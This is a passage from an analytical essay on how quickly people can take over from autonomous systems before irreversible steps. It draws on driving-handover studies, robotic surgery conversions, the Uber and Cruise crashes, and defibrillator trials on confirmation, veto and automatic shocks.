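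If the allegations are true, the TruDi cases also show a weakness in asking a surgeon to confirm an irreversible step. A lawyer for one of the stroke patients told a judge that the surgeon's records gave no sign that the surgeon knew the carotid artery was near. A prompt to confirm the instrument's position would not have helped if the surgeon's answer depended on the same faulty display. The surgeon would need separate evidence, such as the landmark check available before a robot mills bone.

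## How long a person needs to take over

A surgeon who understands the problem still needs time to act on it. *Takeover time* is the time from the machine's request for help, or its failure, to the person's first control input. If takeover time is longer than the time left before the commit point, the surgeon cannot prevent the harm, whatever authority the operating room's rules give them.

Most measurements of takeover time come from cars that can drive themselves in limited conditions while the driver does something else. These cars sound an alarm when they reach a situation they can't handle. One group of researchers has run this kind of test on a surgeon's console.

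### A driving simulator made from a surgical console

In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) attached 3D-printed pieces of steering wheel to the hand controls of a da Vinci console and added sensors to its pedals. The console suited the experiment because users can see the picture only when their head is in the viewer, and a sensor detects whether their head is there.

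Fifteen licensed drivers, mostly young adults, took part. Each began with their head outside the viewer, typing a message on a phone while the simulated car drove itself. After 40 to 60 seconds an alarm sounded and the car handed over control, three seconds before it would reach a pedestrian. The researchers had warned the drivers that they would be penalised for braking unnecessarily. Everyone went through the same four scenarios in the same order.

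| Scenario | Pedestrian | Oncoming car | Drivers who afterwards identified the cause of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps into the road | No | 80% |
| 2 | Stays on the pavement (false alarm) | Yes | 73% |
| 3 | Steps into the road | Yes | 80% |
| 4 | Stays on the pavement (false alarm) | No | 60% |

The mean takeover time was 2.82 seconds in runs that ended in a collision and 2.70 seconds in runs that did not. On average, drivers first steered or braked when only 0.2 to 0.3 of the three seconds remained.

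Most of the collisions were with the kerb, not the pedestrian. An earlier pilot with seven people on the same equipment suggests why. In *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Nagy, Drexler and colleagues explain that the car switched to manual control as soon as the alarm sounded, so it was already drifting out of its lane by the time people looked into the viewer. Nobody was steering for more than two seconds. A surgical robot that asks for help should therefore hold its instruments still until the surgeon has taken control.

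### Speed and understanding

*Situation awareness* is what a person perceives and understands about the current situation, and what they expect to happen next. A surgeon might see red fluid at the edge of the picture, understand that a clip has slipped off an artery, and expect to lose sight of the artery within seconds. A surgeon who sees the fluid but doesn't understand why it is there may respond quickly and still do the wrong thing.

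Levendovics and colleagues measured situation awareness with questions after each run, such as what had caused the alarm and which way the road turned. Drivers averaged 3.87 in runs without a collision and 2.79 in runs with one. Takeover time had no significant correlation with collisions. Over the four scenarios, drivers' scores rose but they did not take over any faster, and they had fewer collisions in the last two. The researchers conclude that understanding the situation matters more than reacting quickly.

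This is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The difference in scores over all the runs could be due to chance (p = 0.078). When analyzed separately, scenarios 3 and 4 showed significant correlations of about −0.60 (p = 0.019) and −0.55 (p = 0.033), but scenarios 1 and 2 did not. Running four tests raises the chance of a false positive, and a common correction for this would require a p-value below 0.0125, which neither result meets.

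The drivers also answered the questions after the run, so a collision may have caused a poor score instead of resulting from poor awareness. Someone who has just hit a kerb may remember less of the scenery. Some questions were about details that a driver can miss and still steer well, such as the colour of the pedestrian's trousers. The lack of a correlation with takeover time among 15 people does not mean that speed is unimportant. A driver who first touches the controls after four seconds cannot avoid something that was three seconds away.

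A driving-simulator experiment by Marios Sekadakis gives better support to the same idea because it varied what drivers were told and observed the result. *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving* compared an ordinary display with one that combined pictures, sounds and vibration and adapted to the driver. With the richer display, drivers noticed the takeover request sooner but took longer to complete the takeover, and they came close to a collision less often. A designer who judged the displays only by takeover speed would have chosen the ordinary one.

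### What drivers need

The average takeover time at the surgical console is similar to that of drivers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found a mean of 2.72 seconds, although the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, takes its overall figure from that meta-analysis.

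Liang and colleagues count a driver as having taken over at the first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Putting a hand back on the wheel does not count. By the same standard, a surgeon who has grasped the hand controls but not yet decided where to move them has not taken over.

Drivers take over much more slowly when nothing seems urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control while they were either monitoring the car or reading a newspaper. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), and their times were longer and varied more with the newspaper. Because the drivers were in no danger, the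 longest time does not predict how long a person would take in an emergency. It does suggest that a person may respond slowly to an on-screen request that does not make clear how little time is left.

Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest people need. Many takeover times are fairly short, but some are much longer. Suppose nine out of ten surgeons take over in 2 seconds and the other takes 10 seconds. A 3-second warning would be longer than the mean of 2.8 seconds but still too short for the slowest surgeon.

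Liang and colleagues therefore recommend giving people a predicted takeover time plus a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

In the studies compared, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over. The recommended time budgets were 6 seconds longer, nearly nine seconds in all, because the first movement of the wheel only begins the manoeuvre that avoids the hazard. But if a warning comes long before any visible problem, people may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

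A recent meta-analysis of 51 studies by Sekadakis and Yannis, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, found that an alert was associated with drivers' takeover times being about 65% shorter. But shorter takeover times were also associated with harder acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. This may be partly because drivers who hurry make mistakes, and partly because emergencies both hurry drivers and lead to crashes whatever the driver does.

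The reviews disagree about how urgency affects takeover time. Sekadakis and Yannis associate urgent requests with 37% longer takeovers, while Liang and colleagues report that drivers generally respond faster to them. The studies define urgency and takeover differently, which may explain the conflict. Because researchers haven't settled the question even for drivers, a robot maker should be wary of applying any single number from driving studies to surgeons.

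The type of warning also affects how quickly people respond. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), another meta-analysis, found that vibration at the hands often produced faster responses than vibration in the seat, though this depended on the context. A surgical console could vibrate its hand controls, but a surgeon supervising an autonomous robot may not be holding them.

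### Emergencies during robotic surgery

A surgeon supervising a robot from a console could often take over faster than a driver who is typing a message, because the surgeon is probably already watching. In some emergencies, however, the surgeon must leave the console, put on sterile clothing and open the patient by hand, which takes minutes.

*Emergent robotic surgery conversions* measured how long six operating teams took to switch from robotic to open surgery in an emergency. Each team operated on a manikin containing a pig's heart and lungs, with fluid pumped through them so that an injured vessel would bleed heavily. During a simulated removal of part of a lung, the surgeon deliberately cut the pulmonary artery, and the team had to convert to open surgery. Converting includes undocking the robot, which means detaching its arms from the patient and moving them out of the way.

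| Stage | Range | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| From the decision to convert until the surgeon is at the bedside | 90–193 s | 132 s |
| From removing the first robotic instrument to removing the last | 89–266 s | 216 s |
| From the order to undock until all the arms are out of the way | 31–214 s | 71 s |

The stages can overlap, so adding their mean times could overstate the total. The first measurement started when the surgeon decided to convert, so it leaves out the time spent noticing the bleeding and trying to control it.

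Four of the teams had trained with a checklist, and they undocked in about 42 seconds on average. The two untrained teams averaged 130 seconds, but one took 46 and the other 214, so nearly all of the difference comes from the slower team. That team also failed to keep pressing on the bleeding vessel while it removed the instruments. The study cites a national database in which surgeons converted 6% of robotic lung operations of this kind to open surgery. Of those conversions, 17.9% were emergencies, or about one operation in a hundred, which is too few for most teams to learn the routine from experience.

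A machine failure can make an emergency worse. In *Design and Implementation of an Emergency Undocking Curriculum for Robotic Surgery*, five teams practised on an artificial model in which a major vessel started to bleed and the robot developed a fault that nobody could clear. The teams therefore could not use the robot to hold the vessel while the surgeon got ready.

In both studies, the surgeon had been steering the robot until the emergency and so knew where the instruments were and what they had just done. Neither study measured a surgeon taking over from a robot working by itself. In the one rabbit operation that the surgeon had to finish by hand, the trained model had not yet moved the arm, so no cut was under way.

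A surgeon who takes over from an autonomous robot halfway through a task has to work out which step it was carrying out, which tissue it is holding and how hard it is pulling. The surgeon may also have to line up the hand controls with instruments that have moved. But a surgeon knows the anatomy far better than a driver knows a stretch of road seen for the first time. The extra work could make surgeons slower than drivers to take over, while their knowledge of the anatomy could make them faster. Only measurements on surgeons could show which effect is larger.

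### Two millimetres from a vessel

The time available for a takeover depends on the tool's distance d from the structure at risk and its speed v:

t = d / v

A tool moving at 5 mm per second toward a blood vessel 2 mm away will reach it in 0.4 seconds. A person with an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds would respond 2.3 seconds too late, when the tool was already 11.5 mm past the vessel's near wall.

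The same formula gives the distance a tool needs for a given response, or the speed at which 2 mm is enough. The times in this table for the automatic stop and the watching surgeon are illustrative assumptions.

| Who or what responds | Response time | Distance covered at 5 mm/s | Highest safe speed at 2 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | 0.05 s | 0.25 mm | 40 mm/s |
| Surgeon watching, with a foot on the stop pedal | 0.5 s | 2.5 mm | 4 mm/s |
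| Distracted person, as in the console experiment | 2.7 s | 13.5 mm | 0.74 mm/s |
| Driver with the recommended buffer | 8.7 s | 43 mm | 0.23 mm/s |
| Surgeon who has to reach the bedside | 132 s | 660 mm | 0.015 mm/s |

The tool also travels v² / 2a while braking, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At 5 mm per second and a deceleration of 100 mm per second squared, this adds only about 0.13 mm. At surgical speeds, the tool covers nearly all of its stopping distance while the person is still noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

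In remote surgery, part of the available time passes before the surgeon can see the problem. *Remote telesurgery in humans* (Barba, Stramiello and colleagues, 2022) found eight reports published up to 2021, covering 73 cases. Six of the reports gave the delay, which ranged from 28 to 280 milliseconds. The longest delay occurred over 15 km on a 5G network, while a gallbladder removal across the Atlantic had a delay of 155 milliseconds, so distance was not the main cause. In the example above, a delay of 280 milliseconds would leave the surgeon 0.12 seconds of the original 0.4.

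There is no agreed safe limit on delay. Barba and colleagues cite experiments in which performance suffered at delays as short as 50 milliseconds, and others suggesting that surgery may become unworkable above about 700 milliseconds. Most publications give only the average delay, although a sudden jump mid-cut would be more dangerous than a steady lag the surgeon can adapt to.

The simplest remedy is to slow the robot down, which isn't necessary everywhere. If a tool covers the last 5 mm before a vessel at 0.5 mm per second, it takes ten seconds instead of one, and the surgeon still has four seconds to respond when the tool is 2 mm away. Doing this for ten cuts would add a minute and a half to the operation. That delay may be too long if a vessel is already bleeding or a clamp is cutting off the blood supply.

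Keeping a greater distance works for structures that the robot should never touch. For example, a planned path could stay 13.5 mm from a major artery when the anatomy allows. But many irreversible steps, such as cutting the cystic duct, require the robot to touch an important structure. The distance is then close to zero, so the robot has to pause with the scissors open around the duct to give the surgeon time to take over.

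To warn a surgeon earlier, a robot has to predict the problem earlier. For a tool that moves at 5 mm per second, a warning 8.7 seconds ahead means predicting a problem 43 mm along the path, in tissue that shifts with every breath. Many of these predictions would be wrong, and surgeons would learn to ignore the warnings. Some robots cannot predict that far ahead. SRT-H plans two seconds of movement at a time, which is less than an average takeover takes.

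The remaining remedy is for the machine to stop by itself and then ask for help. A sensor and a brake can respond within a fraction of a millimetre, and once the tool is in a safe state, it matters much less whether the surgeon takes 3 seconds or 20 to respond. When a fast tool is close to a vessel, only this remedy can work within 0.4 seconds, so the machine needs the authority to stop without permission. It also needs good rules about when to stop and what to do next, which two self-driving cars did not have.

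### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

| Time before impact | Event |
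|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 s | The software predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 s | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

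Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

During the one-second pause, which Uber called "action suppression", the software was supposed to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. But the software didn't alert the operator when the pause began. It sounded an alarm only 0.2 seconds before impact, less than a tenth of the average takeover time. About 19 minutes earlier, the software had sounded an alarm because it was disengaging, and the same operator had taken control after 3 seconds, an ordinary takeover time.

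When the pause began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. By a rough calculation, if it had braked that hard at once, the car would have reached the woman at about 18 mph, and roughly 0.4 seconds later than it did. But the software was designed to brake hard only if that would avoid a collision. Because it calculated that a collision was unavoidable, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

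Uber had introduced the pause because it reasonably feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In the previous year and a half, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. In its report, the NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking. Still, a driver hit from behind usually has a much better chance of surviving than a pedestrian hit at 39 mph.

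The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's software switched off whenever it was driving, partly because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands from the two systems. In Volvo's simulations, the car's own system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. If a surgical robot has an independent safety monitor, and either the monitor or the control program commands a stop while the other commands a movement, the robot should stop.

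Along with the pause, the operator's inattention contributed to the death. She was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But her inattention was a foreseeable result of the job. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down, on a route Uber's cars had already driven about 50,000 times. The investigators described her inattention as a typical effect of automation and criticised Uber for rarely checking on its operators and for reducing the crew from two people to one.

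A surgeon who watches a robot complete hundreds of flawless operations is in much the same position. A head sensor would confirm that the surgeon is at the console but not what the surgeon can see, as the recall of the da Vinci 5 viewer showed.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, another car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

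The best public account of the crash is an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), an independent analysis, relies mostly on their reports and notes that the technical one is redacted. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car had lost track of where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. As a result, it treated the crash as a side impact and did not make an emergency stop.

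After a minor side impact, pulling over makes sense, because a stationary car blocks traffic and someone may run into it. If a person is under the car, moving is about the worst thing it can do. The car had no driver who could get out and look. When the software could not locate someone it had just hit, it should have treated both situations as possible and chosen an action that would do acceptable harm in either. Staying put would have spared the woman the dragging, and would have blocked a lane for a few minutes if the crash had been minor.

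Both the Uber and Cruise cars should have stopped and stayed stopped until a person had checked. Cruise's software moved the car when it should have waited, so a rule that an uncertain machine must always do nothing would have prevented that mistake. But Uber's software needed to brake, and under the same rule its car would have continued through Tempe at more than 40 mph.

A surgical robot's equivalent of a car pulling over is returning its instruments to a starting position. SRT-H does this after every clip and cut. If a clip applier has failed to release the duct, the return movement could tear the duct. A robot that meets unexpected resistance should switch off any cutting current, hold the instrument still and call the surgeon. It should withdraw the instrument only after the surgeon has seen what is between the jaws.

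## Defibrillators that ask, wait for a veto or act alone

A surgical robot can often hold its instruments still until the surgeon has looked at a problem, but a defibrillator usually cannot wait safely, because the patient's heart may already have stopped pumping blood and the harm grows during the delay.

A defibrillator gives the heart an electric shock, which cannot be undone. The shock treats ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's main chambers quiver instead of pumping, and dangerous forms of ventricular tachycardia, in which they beat too fast. Software analyzes the heart's electrical signal to determine whether a shock could correct the rhythm.

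This makes the defibrillator a close comparison for a robot about to take an irreversible step. Manufacturers sell versions that need confirmation, allow a veto or act alone, and researchers have studied them in thousands of patients. Most of these devices follow rules that engineers wrote rather than a trained AI model, so like Mako and ROBODOC they provide little evidence about AI judgement.

### What a minute of delay costs

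The current European guidelines, *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Adult Basic Life Support* (Smyth, van Goor and colleagues, 2025), state that survival falls by 3% to 6% per minute of delay for patients whose rhythm a shock can correct. This is lower than the widely stated figure of about 10% for every minute without treatment, which *Cardiac Arrest*, an article on resuscitation technology, repeats.

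The upper end matches a large Dutch study, *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* (Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues, 2024). It followed 3,723 patients who collapsed in front of a witness and were in ventricular fibrillation when a defibrillator first recorded their rhythm. Each extra minute between the emergency call and the first shock was associated with a 6% lower probability of leaving hospital alive. The first shock ended the fibrillation in 93% of patients who received it within six minutes, but in only 75% of those who waited more than 16 minutes.

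The 6% is a relative loss, so survival after a delay of t minutes is roughly

S(t) = S(0) × 0.94^t

If half of patients would survive with an immediate shock, about 47% would survive with a shock one minute later and 27% with one ten minutes later. A ten-second delay would lower survival only from 50% to 49.5%. A rescuer therefore does little harm by taking a few seconds to press the button, but can do a great deal by never pressing it. These figures are based on an observational study, and patients who waited longer may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

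### Four arrangements

| Device | Who decides on the shock | If the person does nothing | What the person can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic external defibrillator | The device advises a shock and a rescuer presses the button (confirmation) | No shock | Whether anyone is touching the patient |
| Fully automatic external defibrillator | The device, after a spoken warning | Shock | Whether anyone is touching the patient |
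| Wearable defibrillator | The device, unless the patient holds the response buttons (veto) | Shock | Whether the patient is conscious |
| Implanted defibrillator | The device, using settings that a doctor chose earlier | Shock | Usually nothing during the episode |

Both external types are called AEDs (automated external defibrillators), the portable machines found in airports and sports halls. A rescuer sticks two pads to the patient's chest and follows spoken instructions.

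The button on a semi-automatic AED lets the rescuer make sure that nobody is touching the patient before the shock. The rescuer isn't expected to check the machine's assessment of the heart rhythm, which most bystanders could not judge anyway. A surgeon asked to confirm a cut has a harder job, because they have to check the machine's main decision.

### With and without a shock button

Critics of fully automatic AEDs worry that the device might shock a rescuer or bystander, because nobody controls the timing. *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation by untrained lay rescuers* (Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues, 2008) tested this on a manikin. The study randomly assigned 176 untrained people to use a fully automatic or a semi-automatic AED while a bystander held the manikin's upper arm. A test counted as safe only if neither the rescuer nor the bystander was touching the manikin when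 the shock came.

The rescuer and the bystander both stayed clear in 34% of tests with the fully automatic AED and 18% with the semi-automatic one (p = 0.03). Rescuers kept themselves clear about equally often with both devices, so the difference came mainly from the bystander. Hosmans and colleagues suggest that the fully automatic device gave more instructions, and that rescuers who had a button to press paid less attention to the bystander. They had to exclude 26 participants, which left unequal groups of 68 and 82 and could have biased the comparison. Even so, the button is meant to help rescuers keep everyone clear, and the test did not show that it did. Both rates are poor, although people may be less careful around a manikin that cannot shock them. Smyth and colleagues rate the risk to rescuers from accidental shocks as low.

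An earlier experiment found much safer behaviour. In *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005) tested 236 first-year medical students on a manikin, half with each type of defibrillator. The students repeated the test a week later, after a 15-minute lecture that did not cover the specific devices.

| | Semi-automatic | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
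| Mean time to shock, first test | 77.5 s | 85.2 s |
| Mean time to shock, second test | 55.0 s | 59.6 s |
| Delivered the shock safely, first test | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Delivered the shock safely, second test | 95.8% | 97.5% |

These safety figures are probably much higher because no bystander was holding the manikin. The fully automatic AED was slower, partly because of its software. It delivered the shock 21 seconds after starting its analysis, while the other AED was ready for the button press after 18 seconds. Removing a human step can also create a new error if people still expect that step. In the second test, three students with the fully automatic device never delivered a shock because the voice instructions confused them and they switched the device off while looking for a shock button.

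The European guidelines nevertheless say that simulation studies suggest fully automatic AEDs are safer, reduce errors and shorten the time to the shock. They cite the Hosmans trial and *A study comparing the usability of fully automatic versus semi-automatic defibrillation* (Monsieurs, Vogels and colleagues, 2005), which studied untrained nursing students. The results from Beckers and colleagues contradict the claim about speed, at least for the device they tested.

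### Shocks that rescuers did not give

Recordings from real emergencies give better evidence of how people use the shock button. *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,114 AED recordings from 2012 to 2014. The AEDs advised a shock 1,091 times, and that advice was wrong 44 times (4%). Operator errors caused 28 of the 44, device faults caused 15, and one was unexplained. Smyth and colleagues cite continuing chest compressions during the AED's rhythm analysis as a typical operator error.

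In 59 cases, the AED advised a shock but none followed. The operator failed to deliver it 33 times, someone removed the AED 17 times, and the operator pressed the "off" button eight times. The remaining case had another cause.

The catch rate for wrong advice to shock can also be calculated from the published totals. Of the 1,073 analyses in which the patient had a rhythm that needed a shock, 67 ended without one. In 26 of these, the AED had wrongly advised against a shock. In the other 41, it must have correctly advised a shock that nobody delivered. Of the 59 advised shocks that were not delivered, the remaining 18 were therefore wrongly advised.

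| AED's advice to shock | Number | No shock given |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,047 | 41 (4%) |
| Wrong | 44 | 18 (41%) |

Rescuers were about ten times as likely to withhold an unnecessary shock as a necessary one, though not necessarily because they recognised the AED's error. For example, a patient who starts to move could both disturb the AED's analysis and prompt the rescuer to take the pads off. In total, rescuers withheld 18 unnecessary shocks and 41 necessary ones. The 18 would probably have done little harm, since only two of the unnecessary shocks that patients did receive changed the heart rhythm.

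Zijlstra and colleagues conclude that fully automatic AEDs might prevent most of the errors. A fully automatic AED would probably have delivered the 33 shocks that operators failed to deliver, but it cannot shock a patient after someone has removed it.

The benefit also depends on how fast the automatic device is. If the chance of survival falls by 6% per minute, the extra 7.7 seconds in the students' first test would lower it by about 0.8% for every patient. With a button, a missed shock lowers it by about 12% if the AED tries again two minutes later, but only 4% of correctly advised shocks are missed, so the average loss is about 0.5%. On these figures, the slower automatic AED would do slightly more harm than the one with a button. If a missed shock instead means waiting eight minutes for an ambulance, the average loss rises to 1.5% and the automatic AED is better. A manufacturer could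 remove much of the automatic AED's disadvantage by shortening its warning.

### A veto worn on the body

A wearable defibrillator is a vest for people at high risk of cardiac arrest, who often wear it only while doctors decide whether they need an implant. When the vest detects a dangerous rhythm, it sounds an alarm, and the patient can stop the shock by pressing two buttons at once (Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues, 2023, *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*). If the patient faints and lets go of the buttons, the vest delivers the shock.

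Letting go of the buttons allows the machine to act, whereas letting go of the pedal in Aquablation stops it. Both designs are sensible because a person who lets go may have become unable to act, and each design then leads to the less harmful result.

*Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* reports how often patients in a European registry of 781 wearers used this veto. Ten patients received appropriate shocks for 13 episodes, and a single shock ended each episode. Two patients received an inappropriate shock for a fast rhythm that began in the upper chambers of the heart. Another 22 used the buttons to hold back treatment in 47 episodes, about three times the number of shocks the vests delivered.

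In 23 of those 47 episodes, the fast rhythm came from the upper chambers, so the patients prevented an inappropriate shock. In the other 24, the vest had correctly identified sustained ventricular tachycardia, but the patients were awake, which showed that enough blood was still reaching the brain. The electrical signal alone does not show this, so the veto was useful even when the software was right about the rhythm.

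Patients do not always use the veto. *Experience With the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator in Patients at High Risk* describes 6,043 wearers, of whom 26 (0.4%) received inappropriate shocks. In 13 of these cases, the vest misread the signal, often because of electrical noise, and the patient did not press the buttons to stop the shock. A veto works only if the patient notices the alarm, understands it and responds in time.

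A veto could also block a shock that the patient needs. The European registry found no sign of this. It recorded no ventricular arrhythmia that the vest missed or could not treat, and the two patients who died had heart failure and kidney failure. But the registry included only 781 patients, so it could easily have missed a rare error.

Patients more often miss a needed shock because they have taken the vest off. *Smart Wearables for Cardiac Monitoring* reports that in VEST, a randomised trial in patients who had recently had a heart attack, the vests delivered 20 appropriate and nine inappropriate shocks but did not significantly reduce deaths from arrhythmia. The investigators thought this might be because many patients did not wear them enough. Jeffrey Olgin and colleagues, who published the trial in 2018, reported that only 12 of the 48 people who died in the vest group were wearing the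 vest at the time.

### Longer waits in implanted defibrillators

An implanted defibrillator sits under the skin, usually with a wire running into the heart. It can give a shock or a burst of fast electrical pulses, called antitachycardia pacing, which often ends a ventricular tachycardia painlessly. No one approves either treatment when it happens, but a doctor has decided in advance how fast the heart must beat, and for how long, before the device acts.

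*Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that for years doctors set these devices to act quickly because they believed any delay could lead to sudden death. The quick settings also led to more inappropriate treatment. In an earlier trial, MADIT II, fast rhythms from the upper chambers of the heart accounted for more than 80% of inappropriate shocks, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*.

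MADIT-RIT tested whether the devices should wait. Moss, Schuger and colleagues (2012), in *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three groups. All had a high risk of a dangerous ventricular arrhythmia but had not yet had one. The groups received the same kind of device with different settings:

- **Conventional:** treatment after 2.5 seconds at 170 to 199 beats per minute, and after 1 second at 200 or more.
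- **High-rate:** treatment after 2.5 seconds at 200 or more, and none below that.
- **Delayed:** treatment after 60 seconds at 170 to 199, after 12 seconds at 200 to 249, and after 2.5 seconds at 250 or more.

The researchers followed the patients for an average of 1.4 years. The hazard ratios below compare event rates with those in the conventional group, so 0.21 means a 79% lower rate. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

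| | Conventional (514 patients) | High-rate (500) | Delayed (486) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Hazard ratio | – | 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) |
| Deaths from any cause | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |
| Hazard ratio | – | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |

The result for inappropriate treatment is very strong. But most of the treatments avoided were bursts of pacing rather than shocks, so the trial does not show that longer waits prevent shocks to the same extent.

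The result for deaths is less certain. Only 71 patients died, and the confidence interval for the delayed group just includes 1, so its lower death rate could be due to chance. Fainting, the main danger doctors had expected from waiting, was not significantly more common with the new settings.

Less treatment could plausibly save lives. Noordman and colleagues point out that pacing can turn a tachycardia the patient tolerates into a faster one or into fibrillation. Shocks can also weaken the heart muscle. Observational studies are harder to interpret. In MADIT II, patients who received inappropriate shocks had twice the risk of death, but *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* cites a study in which inappropriate shocks caused by a faulty wire were not associated with a worse prognosis. This suggests that some of the deaths may be due to the atrial fibrillation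 that triggers many inappropriate shocks, and not to the shocks alone. MADIT-RIT avoids this problem because it assigned the settings at random.

### How doctors responded

Other studies also supported more lenient settings. *Inappropriate ICD Shocks in Pediatric and Congenital Heart Disease Patients* reports that PREPARE, which came before MADIT-RIT, gave 700 patients such settings and found fewer shocks than in older trials, with no increase in fainting from arrhythmias. In the Very-High-Rate Registry, doctors set the devices of more than 500 patients to treat only rhythms above 220 beats per minute, and *The Defibrillation Conundrum* reports no deaths attributed to this. Neither study was randomised. In ADVANCE III (2013), a randomised trial, devices counted more heartbeats before acting. Treatments fell by more than a third but deaths did not change significantly, which is a reason not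 to rely too heavily on the lower death rates in MADIT-RIT.

In 2015, four heart rhythm societies issued a consensus statement on programming defibrillators. For patients like those in MADIT-RIT, it recommended that devices wait at least 6 to 12 seconds or 30 heartbeats (nine seconds at 200 beats per minute) before treating a fast rhythm, and that they not treat rhythms slower than about 185 to 200 beats per minute. A later review, *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, advises doctors to use the ADVANCE III settings or either of the new MADIT-RIT settings, and *Temporal trends in the primary prevention of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator selection* now describes this approach as modern practice. But many patients received their implants before the trials, and their devices may keep the old settings until a doctor changes them.

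Noordman and colleagues propose adding a patient veto to implanted devices through a phone or smartwatch. Before treating a fast rhythm, the device would sound an alarm and hold off if the patient pressed a button. The alarm would then repeat, for instance every ten seconds during the first minute and less often after that, to check that the patient was still conscious. If the heart beat faster than a set limit, the device would act even if the patient pressed the button.

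The app does not exist yet, and Noordman and colleagues warn that its alarm could distract a driver, that someone else could press the button when the patient needs a shock, and that criminals might hack the phone. The benefit may also be modest, because better settings have already reduced inappropriate shocks to about 7% of patients over four years.

### Waiting without a person

The delayed group in MADIT-RIT shows that a pause before an irreversible step can be useful even if nobody intervenes, because the device can check whether the fast rhythm continues. About 35% of ventricular tachycardias end by themselves, according to a study that Noordman and colleagues cite, and those patients need no treatment. The wait also became shorter as the danger rose, from 60 seconds to 12 and then to 2.5. A fixed pause would have been too short for the slower rhythms or too long for the fastest.

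A surgical robot could use the same idea, but it would have to move the camera, lift the tissue or clear away more fat before checking again. Waiting gives a defibrillator new evidence with every heartbeat, but a duct looks much the same after ten seconds if the camera and the tissue have not moved. A robot that has mistaken the main bile duct for the cystic duct would probably make the same mistake again from the same view. The robot that removed tumours from gel kidneys took a new picture before every cut, although a person also approved each one.

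The comparison with surgery is limited in other ways. A defibrillator has one main irreversible act and relies mostly on one kind of signal, which directly measures the problem it treats. Doctors have spent decades reading the recordings afterwards and counting the errors. A surgical robot has to choose among many actions using images that may not show the structure at risk. An untrained bystander who forgets to press a button is also poor evidence of how a surgeon would respond to a request for confirmation.

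The risks of error are also almost the opposite of those with the bile duct, where acting wrongly is usually much worse than waiting. Withholding a needed shock can kill the patient within minutes, while most of the wrong shocks in the Dutch AED recordings left the heart rhythm unchanged.

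## When asking for confirmation is worth the delay

An AI should ask for confirmation when asking is likely to prevent more harm than it causes. A robot should therefore usually wait for a surgeon before cutting a bile duct, but a defibrillator should not wait long for anyone's confirmation.

### The decision rule

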